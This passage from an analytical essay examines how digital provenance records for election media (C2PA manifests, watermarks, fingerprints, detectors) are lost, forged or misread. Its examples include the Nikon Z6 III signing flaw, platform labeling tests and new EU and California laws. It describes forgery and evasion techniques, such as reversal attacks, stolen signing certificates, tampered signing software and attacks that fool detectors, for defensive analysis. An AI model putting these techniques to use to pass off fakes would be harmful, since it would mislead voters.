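
Hutson's second premise is that someone else imitates or misrepresents the candidate, which still happens. The day after early voting began in Texas in October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. Signing everything Talarico's campaign published would not have made the video any less believable.

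But in 2026 campaigns and their allies were also producing synthetic media, on a scale that Smith and Hutson did not anticipate in their post. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a Poynter count that puts spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. That implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, which makes it understandable that a company writing in 2023 thought of campaigns as victims. Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90 percent of the ads.

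Many of these ads did not deceive anyone about a candidate. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that some used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11. More than 150 of them, over 70 percent, did not disclose the use of AI.

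A signing tool does nothing about those videos, because campaigns choose whether to use it. The campaign that made the false monologue had no reason to attach a record of the fabrication. It could publish the video unsigned, like most genuine ads, or sign it without mentioning AI, which the standard allows. The signature might even make the ad look more respectable.

Microsoft's other measures depend less on the campaign's cooperation. Its image generators attach credentials whether or not the user wants them, and Leichtman's block on depicting candidates prevents some deepfakes. Neither measure applies to a campaign that uses another company's generator, and Leichtman complained in the interview that some competitors were less disciplined.

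The bill that Smith and Hutson endorsed would have gone further by binding campaigns regardless of which generator they used. It would probably have covered the false monologue if a court found it materially deceptive and not parody. It would not have required a label on an AI-generated street scene used in place of stock footage, because the scene depicts no candidate.

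## How provenance records are lost, forged and misread

Even when a campaign signs its media honestly, the provenance record helps only if it reaches the voter. Hutson's fourth premise is that voters can judge a picture better if they can check its origin and edits, and in November 2023 she and Smith promised a "permanent record" that travels with the content. The Microsoft study by Young and colleagues describes many ways that record can disappear or mislead. It also proposes remedies, but several depend on platforms and camera makers that Microsoft doesn't control.

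### Losing the record and recovering it

A record can be lost without anyone attacking it. A screenshot is a new picture with no manifest, and some social media sites discard the manifest when a user uploads a file. The main remedy Young and colleagues propose is to hide a watermark carrying an ID in the picture and store a copy of the manifest online. If the file has no manifest, a checking tool can read the ID, fetch the stored copy and compare the hash in it with the picture's.

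To find out how much this helps, the researchers assumed favorable conditions, in which the signer works in a secure data center, uses a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together, and keeps databases linking all three. They then counted 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 give high confidence that the file is the one the organization signed. In 16 of those, the attached manifest matches the picture. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored one that matches.

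Some combinations are far more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no provenance until more people use C2PA.

Both routes to high confidence need an exact hash match. For the rally photograph, that has these consequences:

| What happens to the photograph | What the checking tool finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It loses its manifest, but the picture data stays the same | The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash matches | High |
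| It loses its manifest and a platform recompresses it | The watermark and fingerprint lead to the stored manifest, but the hash doesn't match | Low |
| A voter takes a screenshot that damages the watermark | Only the fingerprint leads to the stored manifest, and the hash doesn't match | Lowest |
| A screenshot and further changes defeat the fingerprint too | Nothing | None |

Even a trivial change to the picture data rules out high confidence in its provenance. A matching fingerprint can't restore that confidence, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

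Young and colleagues therefore suggest that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. This would protect voters from false assurance, but a voter who checked the recompressed photograph would learn nothing about it, even though the campaign had signed it.

Young and colleagues want platforms to preserve manifests and to explore adding their own when they transform a file. A platform's manifest could record the recompression as another step in the photograph's history, although voters would have to trust that the platform had changed nothing else.

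### What platforms keep and display

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded the same AI-generated video to eight social media platforms. *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025), a summary of the test, reports that only YouTube disclosed that the video was made with AI, and that its notice was hard to find. OpenAI says it attaches Content Credentials to every video from its Sora app as an "industry standard signature". The Post concluded that the industry was not using the standard, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

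Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month, publishing 516 posts over three weeks. It found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. By March 2026 the results had improved in places. In a repeat test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every image and video from OpenAI's models, IPTC reported. Other gaps began with the companies that made the generators. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that the company did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI service.

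These tests are only indirectly relevant to Hutson's case, because they measured whether platforms label synthetic media, not whether they show that a newsroom or campaign signed a genuine photograph. A platform that strips manifests fails at both. But a platform that reads the manifest only to decide whether to add an "AI" label could score perfectly on these tests without ever displaying the newsroom's name.

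Young and colleagues posted one AI-generated image with Content Credentials to several sites, which presented the same information differently. LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader had declared the use of AI, which someone posting a deepfake to deceive voters has no reason to do.

### Making real pictures look fake, and fake ones real

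Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which leave a record in place but reverse its apparent meaning. Suppose an opponent wants to discredit the genuine rally photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to it. The tool accurately records that AI edited the picture. If a platform reduces that record to an "AI" label, viewers may conclude that the crowd never existed, even though every statement in the manifest is true. A politician seeking the liar's dividend could cite the label as evidence that the photograph is fake.

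The proposed remedy is to give viewers more detail. A checking tool could show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that changed, so that they can judge whether the edit matters. This works on a verification site, but a label in a social media feed has little room for it.

In the opposite attack, an AI-generated picture carries a manifest stating that a camera took it. An attacker might sign the manifest with a stolen certificate, and even a careful checking tool may accept it until someone reports the theft. Young and colleagues propose updating trust lists promptly after such incidents and making certificates reflect how secure the signing device is. They also suggest shared stores of manifests might one day let photographers prove they signed a picture before someone else re-signed it as synthetic.

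Dates are easier to falsify. Cameras have long recorded when a picture was taken in unsigned data, which anyone can edit. Changing the date can make an old catastrophe look like today's news or a current event look old. A checking tool can avoid this by ignoring unsigned data.

### Devices that sign false records

Signing media in a data center is relatively safe because the administrators can protect the signing program and have reason to. Signing on a personal computer is much less safe because the owner can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Security hardware can stop someone from copying the private key, but it does little to stop an unauthorized program on the same machine from using it. Such a program can produce a manifest that contains false statements but has a valid signature and hash.

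Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera or recorder cannot provide high confidence. It needs a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware where the signing program runs and the owner cannot reach it. Phones come closer to this protection than computers do, because Android and iOS protect applications from one another and can report whether someone has tampered with the signing program. That favors a phone application such as Microsoft's over desktop software that signs finished files.

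Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on August 27, 2025, and confirmed a flaw eight days later. The photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to validate a picture taken with a camera that was not certified to sign. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

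Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for the camera, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong. It told customers that credentials on their existing images were no longer valid as proof of provenance. But cameras that had not synchronized with Nikon's online service could still sign images, and the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made them run that check, his images failed. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other verification sites continued to accept the falsified images.

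Horshack thought that Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to check for revocation by default. Golaszewski and colleagues found that approved tools were still inconsistent in checking for revocation in 2026. For a newsroom that relied on such a camera, fabricated pictures could have passed a check, and its own genuine pictures would have lost their proof of authenticity.

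### What viewers make of the marks

Premise 4 requires both a working record and viewers who interpret it correctly. Young and colleagues report "general confusion" about what provenance, watermarks and fingerprints are for, and call education an urgent need. The visible icon for Content Credentials adds to the problem, since anyone can paste a copy of it onto a picture that has no credentials. A viewer would also be wrong to take the icon as proof that the content is true, because even a real credential does not prove that.

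The Microsoft study analyzes how checks behave and leaves detailed user studies to later work. The researchers call for research on how people react when only some of the media they see carries provenance. The study therefore gives no direct support to Hutson's claim that voters judge better with these records. The researchers mention an internal analysis of 14 kinds of risk, including disinformation and the liar's dividend. For some of these risks, which they do not identify, they expected each method to do little to reduce the harm.

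Young and colleagues also expect that as signed media becomes common, people may grow suspicious of unsigned media. This could hurt people who record human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. They cite a 2025 essay by WITNESS, a human rights organization, whose title calls content with and without provenance "Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide". A witness with an old phone in a place where the government has cut off the internet may have the most important footage but can't sign it through a secure data center, and signing on an ordinary offline device gives only weak assurance. Young and colleagues recommend making secure phones and cameras more widely available and teaching the public that a missing provenance record isn't evidence of fakery.

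More detail about who took a picture, where and when makes a provenance record better support for the picture, but it also increases the danger to someone filming soldiers or police. Young and colleagues want provenance laws to treat privacy as critical while letting people include their identity if they choose. Withdrawing it later may not help. SB 1000, a California law enacted in September 2026, requires a warning that personal information in an exported file "cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation", according to the text published by CalMatters (2026).

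### What detectors can add

Young and colleagues concede that capable attackers, including nation states and organized criminals, will be able to defeat even the best versions of all three methods. Malicious content from open-source models will carry no mark at all. The point about nation states matters because Smith and Hutson had warned specifically about authoritarian states. But these limits weaken schemes for labeling fakes more than they weaken Hutson's idea of marking genuine media, because a state that removes the marks from its own deepfake still hasn't forged a campaign's signature.

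Investigators need detectors to identify unmarked fakes. Microsoft's researchers estimate that their own detectors might be about 95 percent accurate on files that come from a known generator and haven't been altered to fool them. Off-the-shelf image detectors do worse, with precision below 70 percent on difficult test sets in research that Microsoft's team cites. Attacks often cut the share of deepfakes that some detectors catch to below 70 percent, and sometimes to below 30. In one of Microsoft's experiments, the success rate of attacks fell from 41 percent to 2 percent after the team trained the detector on the attackers' images.

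Even a detector that is 95 percent accurate can be wrong about half the pictures it flags as fake. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 percent of real pictures and 95 percent of fake ones, and 50 of every 1,000 pictures are fake. It will flag about 48 of the fakes and about 48 of the 950 real pictures. Young and colleagues worry more about the fakes that get through, because people will trust a good detector and its misses will do the most harm.

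They recommend detectors as a last resort when a file has no usable provenance, and as the main defense against open-source models. They do not think detectors can settle a dispute about a genuine recording. In their view, only a digital signature on the original reliably protects against the claim that a real image is fake.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require some of the cooperation that companies did not volunteer. The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format since August 2, 2026. Jarovsky (2026) writes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, and that providers that don't can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires clear labels on deepfakes, according to the European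 Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission's code of practice on marking and labelling is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

A mark that only machines can read won't by itself inform a voter. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects that a provider can fully comply while someone who receives the marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

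California's SB 1000 took effect on September 30, 2026, and removed an earlier duty to offer users a visible label on AI-generated content, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The legislature found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. Providers must still include a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

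Young and colleagues had already objected to similar wording in the earlier version of the law, because no available method meets that requirement. Novices can remove visible marks. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reported that guides to removing Sora's logo appeared within a week of the app's release. Skilled attackers can remove even the best hidden watermarks. California's law applies the requirement only "to the extent it is technically feasible", which makes compliance possible but leaves it unclear how durable a mark has to be.

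The platform rules matter more to Hutson's case. From January 1, 2027, large platforms in California must detect provenance data, tell users about it and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures if keeping them is technically feasible. AB 2713, whose text CalMatters (2026) published, requires platforms to show the name of the AI system or capture device and whether a signature exists. It doesn't list the signer's name, although a broader requirement to identify a file's "origin" might cover it. A platform could therefore tell voters that the rally photograph was signed without naming the campaign as the signer.

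The law doesn't forbid recompression either, so if a platform recompresses a file without signing the change, a voter could still receive a provenance record that fails its check.

Young and colleagues also criticize laws that accept any data in a widely adopted format. Ordinary unsigned camera data can qualify, so a platform might comply by displaying a falsified date. California's requirement that cameras, phones and recorders made from 2028 onward let users attach provenance data to what they capture has the same weakness. The researchers want lawmakers to distinguish secure records from insecure ones, and to raise their demands only as the technology improves.
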